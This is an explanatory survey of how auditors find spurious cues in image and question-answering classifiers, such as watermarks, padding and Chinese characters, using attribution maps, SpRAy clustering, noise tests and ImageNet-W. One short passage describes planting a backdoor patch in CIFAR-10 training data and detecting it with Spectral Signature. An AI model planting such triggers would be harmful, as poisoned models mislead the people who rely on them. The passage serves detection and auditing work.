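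Ribeiro and colleagues also studied a classifier that sorted posts from internet newsgroups into "Christianity" and "atheism". The posts contained header lines and author names that predicted the class, though nobody had planted them. The researchers removed many of these cues from the training data and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy on the test posts fell from 94.0% to 88.6%, but its accuracy on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects rose from 57.3% to 69.0%. Half the pages belonged to each class, so the original classifier did not do much better on them than guessing. This is stronger evidence of harm than an edited photo because the errors were on text that people had written for other purposes.

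### Questions that barely affect the answer

These cases all involve an identifiable cue. A prediction can also be fragile without one, for instance if it stays the same when the meaning of the question changes.

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, examined three networks designed by other researchers: one for questions about photos, one for questions about tables and one for questions about passages of text. They left the weights unchanged during the tests, though they had trained at least the table network themselves. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each word of a question contributed to the network's answer. For the photo network, the baseline was an empty question about the same photo, so the scores measured how much the words added to what the photo already suggested.

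For one photo, the question was "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", and the network correctly answered "very". Only a few words, including "how" and "bricks", received much credit. When the researchers replaced some of the other words to ask "how fast are the bricks speaking on either side of the building", the network still answered "very".

They then measured how common this was. First, they listed the words that most often received the highest credit and deleted all other words from every question in the validation set. When "color" was the only word kept, the network retained more than half of its original accuracy of 61.1%. Most of this remaining accuracy came from the photo, since with completely empty questions the network still retained 44.3% of its original accuracy, or about 27% of answers right. In another test, they replaced the subject of each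 question with an unrelated noun, such as "tweet" or "childhood". Among questions that the network had answered correctly, 75.6% got the same answer as before.

Next, they started the questions with phrases that should make no difference. Some phrases used words that often received high credit, and the control phrases used words that did not.

| Phrase added to the question | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
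| None | | 61.1% |
| "in not a lot of words" | High-credit words | 35.5% |
| "in not many words" | High-credit words | 32.5% |
| "what is the answer to" | High-credit words | 31.7% |
| "answer this" | Control | 55.7% |
| "tell me" | Control | 51.3% |
| "answer this for me" | Control | 49.8% |

The headline figure from this experiment is 19% accuracy, with a question counted as right only if the network answers it correctly with each of the three high-credit phrases. The same calculation for the control phrases gives 46.9%. A real user would add only one phrase, so the figures in the table are a better guide to the loss of accuracy in practice. As the control phrases show, any unfamiliar opening lowers accuracy somewhat, but the phrases built from high-credit words lower it far more, so the attributions did identify words that influenced the answers.

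The table network had a lower initial accuracy, 33.5%. It answers by choosing a series of operations, such as "take the first row" or "find the maximum". For "which nation earned the most gold medals?", it excluded the last row and took the first, which was right only because the table listed the nations in order. Accuracy fell to 23% when the validation tables were altered, including by reordering rows. Four irrelevant phrases, counted together in the same strict way, reduced accuracy to 3.3%, compared with 27.1% for two control phrases.

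For the text network, the researchers used the attributions to predict when an attack would work. Each attack, taken from a set collected by other researchers, added a misleading sentence to a passage without changing the correct answer. Of 1,000 attacks, 508 succeeded. The attacks failed 63% of the time when the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective from the question that had received high attribution, and 40% of the time otherwise.

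*Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (2020) uses the same approach to write difficult questions for networks that might help blind people, who cannot easily check an answer against the photo.

### Confident predictions from a few pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, tested image classifiers for fragility by looking for the smallest part of an image that keeps the classifier confident. They call this a sufficient input subset. For a class c and a confidence threshold τ, it is a minimal set of pixels S for which

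f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

where x_S is the image with every pixel outside S replaced by the average value over all images, and f_c is the network's probability for the class.

To find such a set, a program repeatedly covers the pixel whose covering lowers the network's confidence least, until the whole image is covered. It then uncovers pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold. For an ImageNet photo of 299 by 299 pixels, this would take about 4 billion runs of the network. Carter and colleagues therefore wrote a faster version that uses the gradient to choose 100 pixels to cover at a time. The sets it finds still meet the threshold but may not be the smallest possible.

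They tested three kinds of convolutional network (ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16) that they had trained themselves on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes. They also tested a released CIFAR-10 network trained to resist adversarial changes, which are small edits designed to fool a classifier. For ImageNet, they used released networks, mainly Inception v3 and ResNet50.

On CIFAR-10, the average subset of pixels that gave 99% confidence made up 2% to 3% of the image, or about 25 pixels. When the program kept only the best 5% of each image's pixels, the networks were about as accurate as on whole images. ResNet18's accuracy, for example, fell only from 95.2% to 94.8%. With a random 5% of pixels, its accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing.

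Four people tried to classify 100 of these images, with the following average results:

| Share of pixels shown | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19.2% |
| 30% | 40.0% |
| 50% | 68.2% |
| Whole image (from an earlier study) | about 94% |

For ImageNet photos that Inception v3 classified with at least 90% confidence, it needed on average 9.1% of the pixels to remain that confident. Many of these pixels lay near the borders. For a pizza they traced the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. With only the best 10% of each photo, the accuracy of Inception v3 fell from 77.2% to 73.9%, while that of ResNet50 fell from 76.1% to 45.1%, so the effect varies a lot between released networks.

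### Is a tiny subset a flaw or a real signal?

Carter and colleagues argue that the subsets contain real patterns that people cannot see. They trained new networks on only the selected 5% of each CIFAR-10 image and tested them on the selected 5% of new images. The new networks were nearly as accurate as networks trained on whole images. If the subsets had been meaningless quirks of one network, a new network should not have been able to learn from them.

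There is a problem with this test, however. A trained network had chosen the pixels after seeing the whole image, so the choice itself can reveal that network's answer. If it tended to keep pixels at the top for planes and at the bottom for ships, for example, a new network could name the class from the positions of the dots alone. Carter and colleagues selected pixels for the predicted class instead of the true one. This stops the true label from leaking when the prediction is wrong, but not the prediction itself. Their own results fit this explanation well:

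| Network that chose the pixels | Its accuracy on them | New network trained on them | New network's accuracy on them | Accuracy of that design with whole images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 94.8% | ResNet20 | 94.9% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 94.8% | VGG16 | 94.9% | 93.7% |
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | ResNet18 | 92.5% | 95.2% |
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | VGG16 | 92.5% | 93.7% |
| VGG16 | 93.3% | ResNet20 | 92.1% | 92.5% |
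| VGG16 | 93.3% | ResNet18 | 92.6% | 95.2% |

The new network's accuracy depends on which network chose the pixels. When ResNet18 chose them, ResNet20 did better with 5% of each image than with all of it. The remaining pixels probably carried a hint about the image's class, since deleting 95% of an image would otherwise be unlikely to help.

Random pixels carry no such hint, but they still hold a surprising amount of information. New networks trained on a random 5% of each CIFAR-10 image reached 50% to 54% accuracy. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, an Inception v3 trained on a random 10% of each image reached 64.5%, compared with 71.4% for a selected 10%. The experiment with selected pixels therefore overstates how much information sparse pixels contain.

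Another result suggests that many of the subsets are peculiar to one network. One ResNet18 classified the subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting weights, classified the same subsets with only 25.8% accuracy. The other two designs scored 29.2% and 27.5%. These scores are closer to the human score of 19.2% than to the first network's score. The low human score is therefore weaker evidence about human eyesight than it first appears, because other networks also did poorly on those pixels.

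The network also may not depend on a sufficient subset when it sees the whole image. The plate and the pizza may each be sufficient for "pizza", like the two watermarks in the earlier example. An image with 95% of its pixels covered is unlike anything in the training data, so a network's confidence on it may reveal little about its behaviour on ordinary photos. Photos of empty plates would better test whether the plate causes errors.

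Carter and colleagues do have some evidence that the problem affects whole images. The subsets were smaller for images that the networks misclassified, although the networks' lower confidence on those images should have made the subsets larger. They also found that randomly deleting a fifth of the pixels during both training and testing made the subsets larger. For ResNet18, this raised accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged images from 75.1% to 80.4%, and lowered accuracy on clean images by one percentage point. However, training with missing pixels might help with damaged images for other reasons.

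The study gives good evidence that these classifiers can be confident about images with almost no recognisable content. That is a flaw if people rely on the confidence score to reject strange inputs. The evidence that the classifiers use the same pixels in normal photos is much weaker.

### How chosen examples mislead

A single well-controlled case can establish that a behaviour exists. Comparing the same car with and without the tag shows that the tag can make the Fisher-vector classifier report a horse, however many other photos it classifies correctly. But one case doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs. Suppose an auditor reads 500 maps and publishes three that highlight a watermark. Readers couldn't tell from those three whether the network used watermarks in 3 of the 500 photos or in 300.

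Selecting striking cases also favours mistakes by the explanation method. If a method gives a badly wrong map for one photo in a hundred, it will give about five such maps for 500 photos, and these may well be among the strangest and most publishable.

*How Much Can I Trust You?* (Bykov, Müller and colleagues, 2020) examines a photo that VGG16, a released ImageNet network, classified as "castle". An ordinary LRP map assigned positive relevance to both the castle and a lamppost. The researchers then computed many maps of the same photo, each with a different random selection of the network's units switched off. The castle's relevance stayed positive even in a cautious summary of these maps, while the lamppost's ranged from negative to positive. Somebody who saw only the first map could easily have reported that the network relied on the lamppost. Erasing the lamppost and measuring the change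 in the "castle" logit would be a more direct check.

To estimate a rate, the auditor has to choose the photos before seeing the maps. If the auditor removes the tags from 50 randomly chosen tagged horse photos and the network stops recognising the horse in 10 of them, the rate is about 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 33%. Mudrakarta and colleagues similarly ran their altered questions over a whole validation set, so their percentages are better evidence of how often the model fails than their single example about talking bricks.

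Inspecting maps one at a time can also miss a fault. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked through maps for all 20 classes without noticing that their fine-tuned deep network, which had passed the horse test, used the padding at the edges of photos to recognise aeroplanes. They discovered this only when they used a computer to group the maps.

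## Clustering attribution maps, and the watermark in ImageNet models

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which groups the attribution maps for one class by the places they highlight, so an auditor can look at a few photos from each group instead of hundreds of maps. A team that included three of the same researchers later used an extended version to search a released ImageNet network for spurious cues. One cue they found, Chinese characters printed across photos of cardboard boxes, also affects dozens of other models.

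### How SpRAy groups the maps

The auditor first computes an attribution map for each available photo of one class. Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP, but the later steps also work with maps from other methods. The auditor then shrinks all the maps to the same small size so that a program can compare them cell by cell. Maps with a bright bottom left corner are now close to each other, whatever the photos show.

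The next step turns these comparisons into a graph, in which each map is a point and lines join it to the maps most similar to it. A matrix A records the result. Its entry Aᵢⱼ is the similarity of maps i and j, or zero if no line joins them. From A, the program calculates a second matrix, the graph Laplacian:

L = I − D^(−1/2) · A · D^(−1/2)

Here I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix containing each map's total similarity to the others. The program then finds the eigenvectors of L. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per map, that L only scales by a constant, its eigenvalue. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues give similar numbers to strongly linked maps.

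Suppose two maps highlight a horse and two highlight a source tag. The similarity is 1 within each pair and 0.1 between maps from different pairs. Each map's similarities to the other three sum to 1.2, and the eigenvalues of L are 0, 0.33, 1.83 and 1.83. The eigenvector for 0 has the same number for all four maps, so it doesn't separate them. The eigenvector for 0.33 is proportional to (1, 1, −1, −1), which puts the horse maps on one side and the tag maps on the other.

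The first few eigenvectors together form the spectral embedding, which gives each map a short list of coordinates. An ordinary clustering program then groups the maps by these coordinates. The number of small eigenvalues before a large jump, called an eigengap, suggests how many groups to look for. In the example, two small eigenvalues come before the jump, so there are probably two groups. If all four maps were equally similar, the eigenvalues would be 0, 1.33, 1.33 and 1.33, and the jump after the first would suggest a single group.

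Finally, the auditor looks at some photos and maps from each group, starting with the groups far from the rest. A person has to do this because the program has no information about which cues are legitimate.

Clustering the attribution maps groups the photos by what the classifier used, so a tagged photo and an untagged one may end up in different groups even if they look much alike. Clustering the photos themselves would be simpler, but it would group them by what they show, such as brown horses in fields.

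### Source tags and blue padding

SpRAy produced four groups of horse photos for the Fisher-vector classifier that recognised horses by a source tag. The maps in one group highlighted the horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other equipment from riding events. The maps in the other two groups highlighted the tag, with upright photos in one group and wide photos in the other. The tag probably formed two groups because its position in the shrunken map depends on the photo's shape. A cue that appears in a different place in every photo would be harder to find this way.

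The researchers already knew about the tag. With SpRAy, they made a new discovery in the deep network they had fine-tuned for comparison. The eigenvalues for its "aeroplane" maps had large gaps, which showed that the maps fell into well-separated groups. In one group, the relevance lay along the edges of the image.

The network accepts only square images, so the researchers added strips of padding to photos of other shapes. For aeroplane photos the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. When the researchers padded the photos differently, the network's output changed substantially, which confirms that it used the padding.

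Preparing the photos introduced this cue, so a search through the originals would not have revealed it. Lapuschkin and colleagues released the network in the Caffe Model Zoo, a public collection. Anyone who downloads it and pads photos with black, for example, may get different scores for aeroplanes than the developers did.

### A score for ranking a thousand classes

With 20 classes, an auditor can compare the eigenvalues by eye. ImageNet has 1,000, so Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, gave each class a separability score, τ, which measures how cleanly its maps fall into clusters. They divided the maps of a class into clusters in several ways, for example with different numbers of clusters, and calculated the separability R of each division. The score is the average:

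τ = (1/m) · Σ R(C)

where m is the number of divisions and the sum runs over each division C. To calculate R, they used Fisher discriminant analysis, which compares the distance between clusters with the spread inside them. In one dimension, leaving aside a normalising step, this is

R = Σₖ (μₖ − μ)² / Σₖ Σᵢ (xᵢ − μₖ)²

where μ is the mean of all the maps' coordinates, μₖ is the mean of cluster k, and the inner sum covers the maps in that cluster. If four maps have the coordinates 0, 1, 9 and 10, and the first two form one cluster, then R = 40.5/1 = 40.5. With coordinates of 0, 3, 7 and 10, R is only 24.5/9 = 2.7. A high τ therefore means that the network treats some photos of the class very differently from others. It doesn't follow that either treatment is wrong.

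Anders and colleagues tested the score on coloured digits, where they knew the cue. They trained ten networks on MNIST, a collection of small white-on-black images of handwritten digits. For each network, they chose one digit and coloured 20% of that digit's training images. They then coloured every validation image. A network that had learned the colour as a cue would tend to label all of these images as the chosen digit.

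All ten networks got 98% to 99% of the uncoloured images right, and all did worse on the coloured ones. When the chosen digit was 0, 3, 6, 7 or 9, accuracy on the coloured images fell below 30%, and the score τ was high, as it should be. When the digit was 8, τ was close to zero even though the network often labelled coloured images of other digits as 8, so τ failed to reveal a cue that the network had learned. When the digit was 1, τ was high but the colour misled the network comparatively little.

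### Why a backdoor is easier to find

Anders and colleagues also tried Spectral Signature, a detector that needs no attribution maps and that other researchers had designed to find backdoors. A backdoor is a trigger that an attacker plants in the training data so that the network gives the attacker's chosen label to any image with the trigger.

For this test they used a grey patch of 3 by 3 pixels and the small images of CIFAR-10. In one training set they put the patch on 25% of the aeroplane images to imitate a natural spurious cue. In the other they put it on 10% of all images and relabelled those images "aeroplane" to create a backdoor. They trained a simple convolutional network on each set.

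The detector takes the network's internal features a for every training image labelled "aeroplane" and finds the direction v in which the features vary most. It then scores each image by its distance from the average ā in that direction:

s = ((a − ā) · v)²

They measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen image with the patch scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 1.0 for the backdoor and barely above 0.5 for the natural-style cue.

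The difference makes sense. Most images with the backdoor show frogs, ships or other things that look out of place among aeroplanes, and the patch is the only reason to call them aeroplanes. The images with the natural-style cue are ordinary aeroplane pictures with a small extra mark. They vary more in many other ways, such as the amount of sky, and this variation probably determines the direction v.

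An auditor therefore cannot rely on a backdoor scan to find spurious cues. The result supports SpRAy less strongly, because Anders and colleagues did not run SpRAy on these two networks or check by intervention that the first network used the patch. Both networks were also poor classifiers, with validation accuracies of 49.1% and 46.6%.

### What the clusters showed in VGG-16

The study mainly examined the ImageNet network VGG-16. According to the paper's appendix, the weights came from the public model zoo of PyTorch, a widely used software library, so the study audited a released network.

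To check the ranking, the researchers looked by hand for possible spurious cues in 103 classes: the 20 with the highest τ, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Within the top 20, classes with a higher τ were more likely to contain a possible cue, and the AUC was high. In the other two groups the AUC was close to 0.5, so τ predicted cues little better than chance.

This check does not fully support the conclusion of Anders and colleagues that a large τ is an excellent indicator of Clever Hans behaviour. The AUC within the top 20 measures how well τ ranks those classes against each other, not whether they contain more cues than other classes. The 63 random classes are a fairer test because they can have any score, and there τ was little better than chance. The researchers also decided for themselves what counted as a cue, and the network does not necessarily use a cue that a person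 can see in the photos. A better reason than the AUC to start with the top classes is that the researchers found cues only sporadically in the other groups. Even the bottom 20 contained some, so a class with a low score may still have cues.

"Laptop" stood out in the ranking because many of its photos were nearly identical. They showed a computer-generated laptop lid from the same angle on a white background, and only the pattern printed on the lid varied. Other classes had clusters with these features in common:

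| Class | What the photos in the cluster shared |
|---|---|
| Carton | Chinese characters across the centre |
| Garbage truck | A watermark in the bottom left corner |
| Mountain bike | A grey border and a watermark |
| Stole (a kind of shawl) | The head of a shop mannequin |
| Stole | Rounded corners |
| Jigsaw puzzle | The outlines of puzzle pieces |
| Swimming trunks | Bare male torsos |

Some of these are less clearly spurious than the others. A lid is part of a laptop, so the laptop cluster mainly reveals near-duplicates in the data. Puzzle pieces make a picture a jigsaw puzzle, and in many of the photos their outlines are the only evidence for the label. Every stole photo with rounded corners also shows the same person in the same blue stole, so an auditor cannot tell from these photos alone whether the network uses the corners or the stole.

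The torsos did not show up clearly in maps of the input pixels, probably because a torso can appear anywhere in a photo. To find such cues, Anders and colleagues stopped LRP partway through the network and clustered the relevance of the internal features. The clusters were most distinct at the input for "laptop" and "mountain bike", but at an intermediate layer for "swimming trunks".

They then removed one cluster at a time and recalculated τ to see which contributed most to it. For "swimming trunks", the first two of the 32 clusters were ordinary pictures of trunks, and the torsos came third. An auditor who looked only at the top cluster of each class would have missed the torsos.

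### Pasting the cues into other photos

A cluster of maps that highlight a watermark is only a pattern in the maps, so Anders and colleagues tested some of the cues directly. They copied the cues from the original photos and pasted them into every photo of a validation set covering 100 classes. If a cue makes the network predict its class, accuracy on the other 99 classes should fall.

They ran these tests on copies of VGG-16 that they had fine-tuned on the 100 classes for up to ten epochs (passes through the training data). Some copies were part of an attempt to remove the cues, but the results below are for the comparison copies, which they fine-tuned on unchanged photos.

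| Cue pasted into every photo | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Puzzle-piece outlines | Collapse |
| Chinese characters from "carton" | Clear fall |
| Mannequin head | Small fall |
| Small Latin-letter watermark from "carton" | Small fall |
| Rounded corners | Hardly any |
| Watermark from "garbage truck" | Hardly any |

Pasting the garbage-truck watermark into images had almost no effect, even though the attribution maps had highlighted it strongly and its cluster lay far from the other photos of the class. Anders and colleagues call this somewhat surprising. An auditor who relied only on the maps would have treated the watermark, which appears to be harmless, the same as the Chinese characters, which are a harmful cue.

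The watermark may raise the "garbage truck" logit, but not enough to change labels, or it may have an effect only in combination with parts of a truck. Fine-tuning may also have weakened its effect, or the LRP maps may have overstated its importance.

Measuring the "garbage truck" logit before and after pasting would help decide between these. If it rose, the network would be using the watermark, but with little harmful effect. If it didn't change, erasing the watermark from real truck photos would test whether it matters only next to a truck. The published results for the pasted cues give only accuracy and changes in the maps, so they don't settle the question.

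The small watermark on the carton photos, from the shopping site Alibaba, is weak evidence for any one ImageNet class because it appears in many of them. It also sits at the edge of the photo, where the random cropping used in training often removes it.

Some cues, such as a mannequin head that appears in many positions and poses, are hard to copy and paste. For each of these, Anders and colleagues computed a concept activation vector from photos of the class with and without the cue, then added the vector to the network's activations for every validation photo. This time they used the public VGG-16 weights without fine-tuning. They scaled each photo's logits so that the largest absolute value was 1. Adding the "mannequin head" vector at an intermediate layer lowered the average scaled logit of the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48 and raised that of "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53.

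They did the same with two networks they had fine-tuned from VGG-16 themselves. One classified skin lesions, and in its training data colourful plasters appeared only next to harmless moles. Adding the "plaster" vector near the end of the network's convolutional layers raised the average probability of "harmless mole" from 51% to 94% and lowered that of the correct class from 97% to 11%. The other network classified faces as male or female, and adding a "shirt collar" vector raised the average probability of "male" from 51% to 94%.

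These changes are large, but they are weaker evidence than the effect of pasting a watermark into an image. The vector may contain other features that accompany the cue. The "shirt collar" vector, for example, also seemed to respond to uncovered ears. Adding the vector may also produce activations that no real photo would, so the figures don't show how the network would treat a photo of a woman in a collared shirt.

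### ImageNet-W

The Chinese characters on "carton" images clearly affected accuracy, and two further studies examined them in other released models. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) present the cue as newly discovered, although Anders and colleagues had described it two years earlier. Li and colleagues add that the characters are the names of carton factories or of people to contact there, so the photos probably come from sellers' web pages.

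None of the 50 carton photos in ImageNet's validation set has such a watermark. ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% of validation photos overall. Ordinary test accuracy therefore hinted at the problem in this case, because the carton photos lacked the cue. But to find a watermark cluster, an auditor would have had to run SpRAy on the training photos.

Li and colleagues also computed Grad-CAM maps for ResNet-50, which highlighted the watermark on carton photos. They note that such maps are hard to interpret, because the watermark lies on top of the box and a bright region could mean that the network is using either one. Adding the watermark to photos without one avoids this difficulty. When the researchers did this, ResNet-50 changed its label to "carton" for photos of a hen, an ostrich and a tiger shark that it had recognised correctly, and for some carton photos that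 it had labelled "cradle", "printer" or "paper towel".

To measure the effect on any model, Li and colleagues built ImageNet-W, a copy of the ImageNet validation set with a half-transparent white watermark across the centre of every photo. The watermark is the Chinese word for "shortcut", written three times. The two main figures they report for each model are the change in accuracy over all 1,000 classes and the change on the carton photos. If the watermark merely got in the way, it should make cartons harder to recognise too, but a network that uses it as a cue for cartons should do better on them.

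All 32 models they tested lost accuracy overall, by between 3.1 and 26.7 percentage points, but did better on carton photos, by between 6 and 52 points. The table shows some of the results, with changes in percentage points. "ViT" stands for vision transformer.

| Model | Main training data | Accuracy without watermark | Change, all classes | Change, carton photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 |
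| RegNet-32gf | ImageNet | 80.8% | −14.1 | +32 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 75.9% | −8.7 | +34 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 |
| MAE, ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 86.9% | −3.5 | +30 |
| SWAG, ViT-H/14 | 3.6 billion Instagram photos, then ImageNet | 88.5% | −3.1 | +18 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection of captioned web images | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 |
| CLIP, ViT-H/14 | 2 billion captioned web images (LAION-2B) | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 |

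Larger models and models with more training data lost much less accuracy. Their gain on carton photos shrank less, staying at about 30 points for the transformers trained only on ImageNet. So these models still use the watermark as evidence for "carton", but it seldom outweighs a clearly visible hen or shark.

The training method also mattered. A ResNet-50 trained with CutMix, which pastes pieces of one training photo into another, lost 14.8 points instead of 26.7. Another, trained on images with altered textures to make it rely more on shape, gained 52 points on carton photos, more than any other model. Reducing its reliance on texture may have increased its reliance on the watermark.

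The evidence that CLIP uses the watermark as a cue is weaker than the evidence for ResNet-50. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and Li and colleagues tested it without any training on ImageNet's labels. They found watermarked carton photos in LAION, so the model could have learned the cue there. They call this the first real-world example of such a cue in a dataset of billions of images. But each carton photo in the test counts for two percentage points, so a gain of 12 points is six photos. For the CLIP model trained on OpenAI's data, the average probability of "carton" on those photos rose by only 1.75 points. On ImageNetV2, a newer set of photos with the same classes but only ten cartons, two of the CLIP models recognised no more cartons with the watermark than without it. ResNet-50 lost 26.1 points on the newer photos, almost the same as before.

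### How much of the damage comes from the carton cue

The association with cartons doesn't explain all of the lost accuracy. For ResNet-50, the average probability of "carton" over all photos rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%, but accuracy fell by 26.7 points. Average probabilities don't convert exactly into label counts, but the model probably assigned many of the newly misclassified photos to classes other than "carton". For the CLIP model trained on OpenAI's data, the average probability of "carton" rose by only 0.01 points while accuracy fell by 4.4 points, so the carton cue can explain almost none of that loss.

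A comparison of different watermarks on ResNet-50 helps to separate the effects.

| Text of the watermark | Change, all classes | Change, carton photos |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, "shortcut" three times | −26.6 | +40 |
| Chinese, "one two three four five six" | −6.1 | +22 |
| Korean, "shortcut" twice | −12.3 | +34 |
| Japanese, "shortcut" | −2.7 | +18 |
| Arabic, "shortcut" | −7.8 | +4 |
| English, "shortcut" | −6.4 | +8 |
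| "abcdefghijkl" | −5.5 | +4 |

The loss over all classes has no clear relation to the type of script. Chinese numbers caused about as much loss as English or Arabic text, and Japanese caused the least. On carton photos, the three East Asian scripts produced gains of 18 to 40 points, while the others produced gains of 4 to 8. We would expect this pattern if ResNet-50 had learned the look of Chinese characters as a sign of a carton, and if text of any kind also interferes with classification.

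Li and colleagues chose the first watermark for ImageNet-W because it had the largest effect and looks most like the watermarks in the training photos. The loss of 26.7 points is therefore close to a worst case. The same network lost less than a quarter as much with the Chinese numbers, whose characters are simpler.

### Other classes that respond to Chinese characters

Some of the missing photos may have gone to classes that nobody had suspected. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) tested 20 released ImageNet networks, including AlexNet, GoogLeNet, four versions of VGG, four of ResNet, three of DenseNet and two transformers. They made four watermarked copies of each of 998 ImageNet photos, using seven Chinese characters for one copy, seven Latin letters for another, seven Hindi characters for the third and seven digits for the fourth. The characters and their position were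 random, so the test did not depend on a particular word or place.

For each of the 1,000 classes, they calculated how well its logit alone separated the watermarked photos from the originals, using the AUC. An AUC of 1 means that the logit is always higher on watermarked photos, and 0.5 means that the watermark makes no difference to the ranking. An AUC near 0 also shows sensitivity, since the logit is then consistently lower on watermarked photos. They therefore measured the strength of the response as

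d = max(AUC, 1 − AUC)

The AUC compares all the photos with each other, so a tiny shift in a logit does not produce a high value. If a logit is normally distributed across photos, a watermark that raises it by one standard deviation gives an AUC of 0.76. An AUC of 0.95 requires a shift of about 2.3 standard deviations.

Chinese characters had a much stronger effect than the other three scripts. Besides "carton", the classes "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" responded to them in many of the networks. Online shops sell all of these goods, so the explanation may be the same as for cartons, but Bykov and colleagues did not count the watermarks in each class's training photos. Some other classes had consistently lower logits when Chinese characters were present. The classes that responded most to Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits included "web site" and "book jacket", where text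 is a reasonable cue.

Nearly all of the networks had some sensitive classes, and GoogLeNet had 285 out of 1,000. A class counts as sensitive if its logit responds, whether or not the predicted label changes. ImageNet-W measures label changes, but with only one fixed watermark. Together, the two studies make it very likely that the carton cue is part of a wider response to Chinese text.

The response also appeared in the penultimate layer, where DenseNet-161, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet each had several features with d above 0.95. People who reuse these networks often keep all the layers up to this one and train only a new final layer. A new classifier for, say, furniture could then respond to Chinese characters even if its training photos contain none.

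### Tests on newer models

In most of the more recent watermark experiments, researchers added the watermarks themselves. *SwordBench* (2026) adapts ImageNet-W by printing class names, such as "church", across photos from ten ImageNet classes. The researchers added the matching name to each photo while training classifiers on features from CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP, to make the classifiers sensitive to it. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using photos with a "© PHOTOSTOCK" watermark and a background that usually matched the class. The network classified 98.9% of photos correctly when they resembled its training data, but only 66.5% in the worst group of photos. Training it to ignore one cue made it rely more on the other.

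Both experiments show that classifiers built on pretrained networks can still learn a watermark when the training data rewards it. Neither experiment tests the natural carton cue, and DINOv2 and SigLIP both date from 2023, so it is still unknown whether models released in 2025 and 2026 react to Chinese characters as the older ones did. An auditor could find out with little work, because Li and colleagues published the code that adds their watermark. The auditor would run a new classifier on the 50,000 validation photos twice, once with the watermark and once without. Repeating the test with a watermark in another script would show how much of any drop in accuracy comes from text in general.

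## Screening the internal features of ImageNet classifiers

Anders and colleagues searched VGG-16 by clustering attribution maps, which requires computing one map per photo. An auditor can also start from the network's internal features. The penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 of them, often called neurons, and each class's logit is a weighted sum of these features plus a constant. The weights show which classes depend on a feature. If people can also tell what each feature responds to, they can cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes with a few thousand judgements.

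### Salient ImageNet

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2022) inspected a robust ResNet-50, meaning one trained on adversarially altered images. Robust networks classify fewer photos correctly than standard ones, but their internal features more often match things people can recognise, such as water or wires.

For each class i, they ranked the features by their average contribution to the logit:

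importance of feature j = wᵢⱼ × (average of φⱼ over the photos that the network labels i)

where φⱼ is the value of the feature and wᵢⱼ is its weight for the class. They kept the top five features per class.

Five crowd workers then judged each pair of class and feature. They saw the five photos that activated the feature most, heatmaps of where it responded, and copies of the photos that a program had altered to increase the feature's activation. The altered copies helped when a heatmap was ambiguous. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the feature responded to the wires. A feature counted as "core" if most of the workers placed it on the main object, and as spurious if most placed it on a separate object or the background.

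The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features from 232 classes to be spurious. These 160 features belonged to 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five features were spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the screen to all 1,000 classes and reported 630 spurious features out of 5,000, in 357 classes. One feature, which probably responds to mountains, was spurious for "ski" and "marmot" but core for "volcano".

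By this definition, a spurious cue can still be sensible evidence. For example, the flame of a match is not part of the matchstick, but Singla and colleagues point out that it is a good sign that a matchstick is present.

### Noise tests on released networks

The workers' labels describe the features of one robust network. To test others, Singla and Feizi added random noise to the part of the photo where a feature responds:

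x′ = x + σ(z ⊙ m)

Here z is the noise, m is a mask with values between 0 and 1, ⊙ multiplies them pixel by pixel, and σ sets the strength. They preferred noise to black patches because a black patch can lower accuracy by itself. At σ = 0.25 a person can still recognise the photo. Each test used the 65 training photos of the class that activated the feature most. An ordinary ResNet-50 lost a lot of accuracy on some of them:

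| Class | Spurious feature under the noise | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Space bar | Other keys | 46.2 |
| Band Aid | Fingers | 41.5 |
| Plate | Food | 32.3 |
| Butterfly | Flowers | 21.5 |
| Potter's wheel | Vase | 21.5 |

The network's accuracy on clean photos of the class "drake" was 95.4%. Noise on a spurious feature, such as the water, lowered it by at least 41.5 points, while noise on a core feature, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. This criterion is lenient because it can compare a class's most damaging spurious feature with its least damaging core feature.

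On average across classes, four released networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious features as from noise on core features. Singla and Feizi concluded that the networks do not distinguish between the two. The follow-up study found problems with this comparison, because the two averages came from different photos and the masks for spurious features often covered part of the object.

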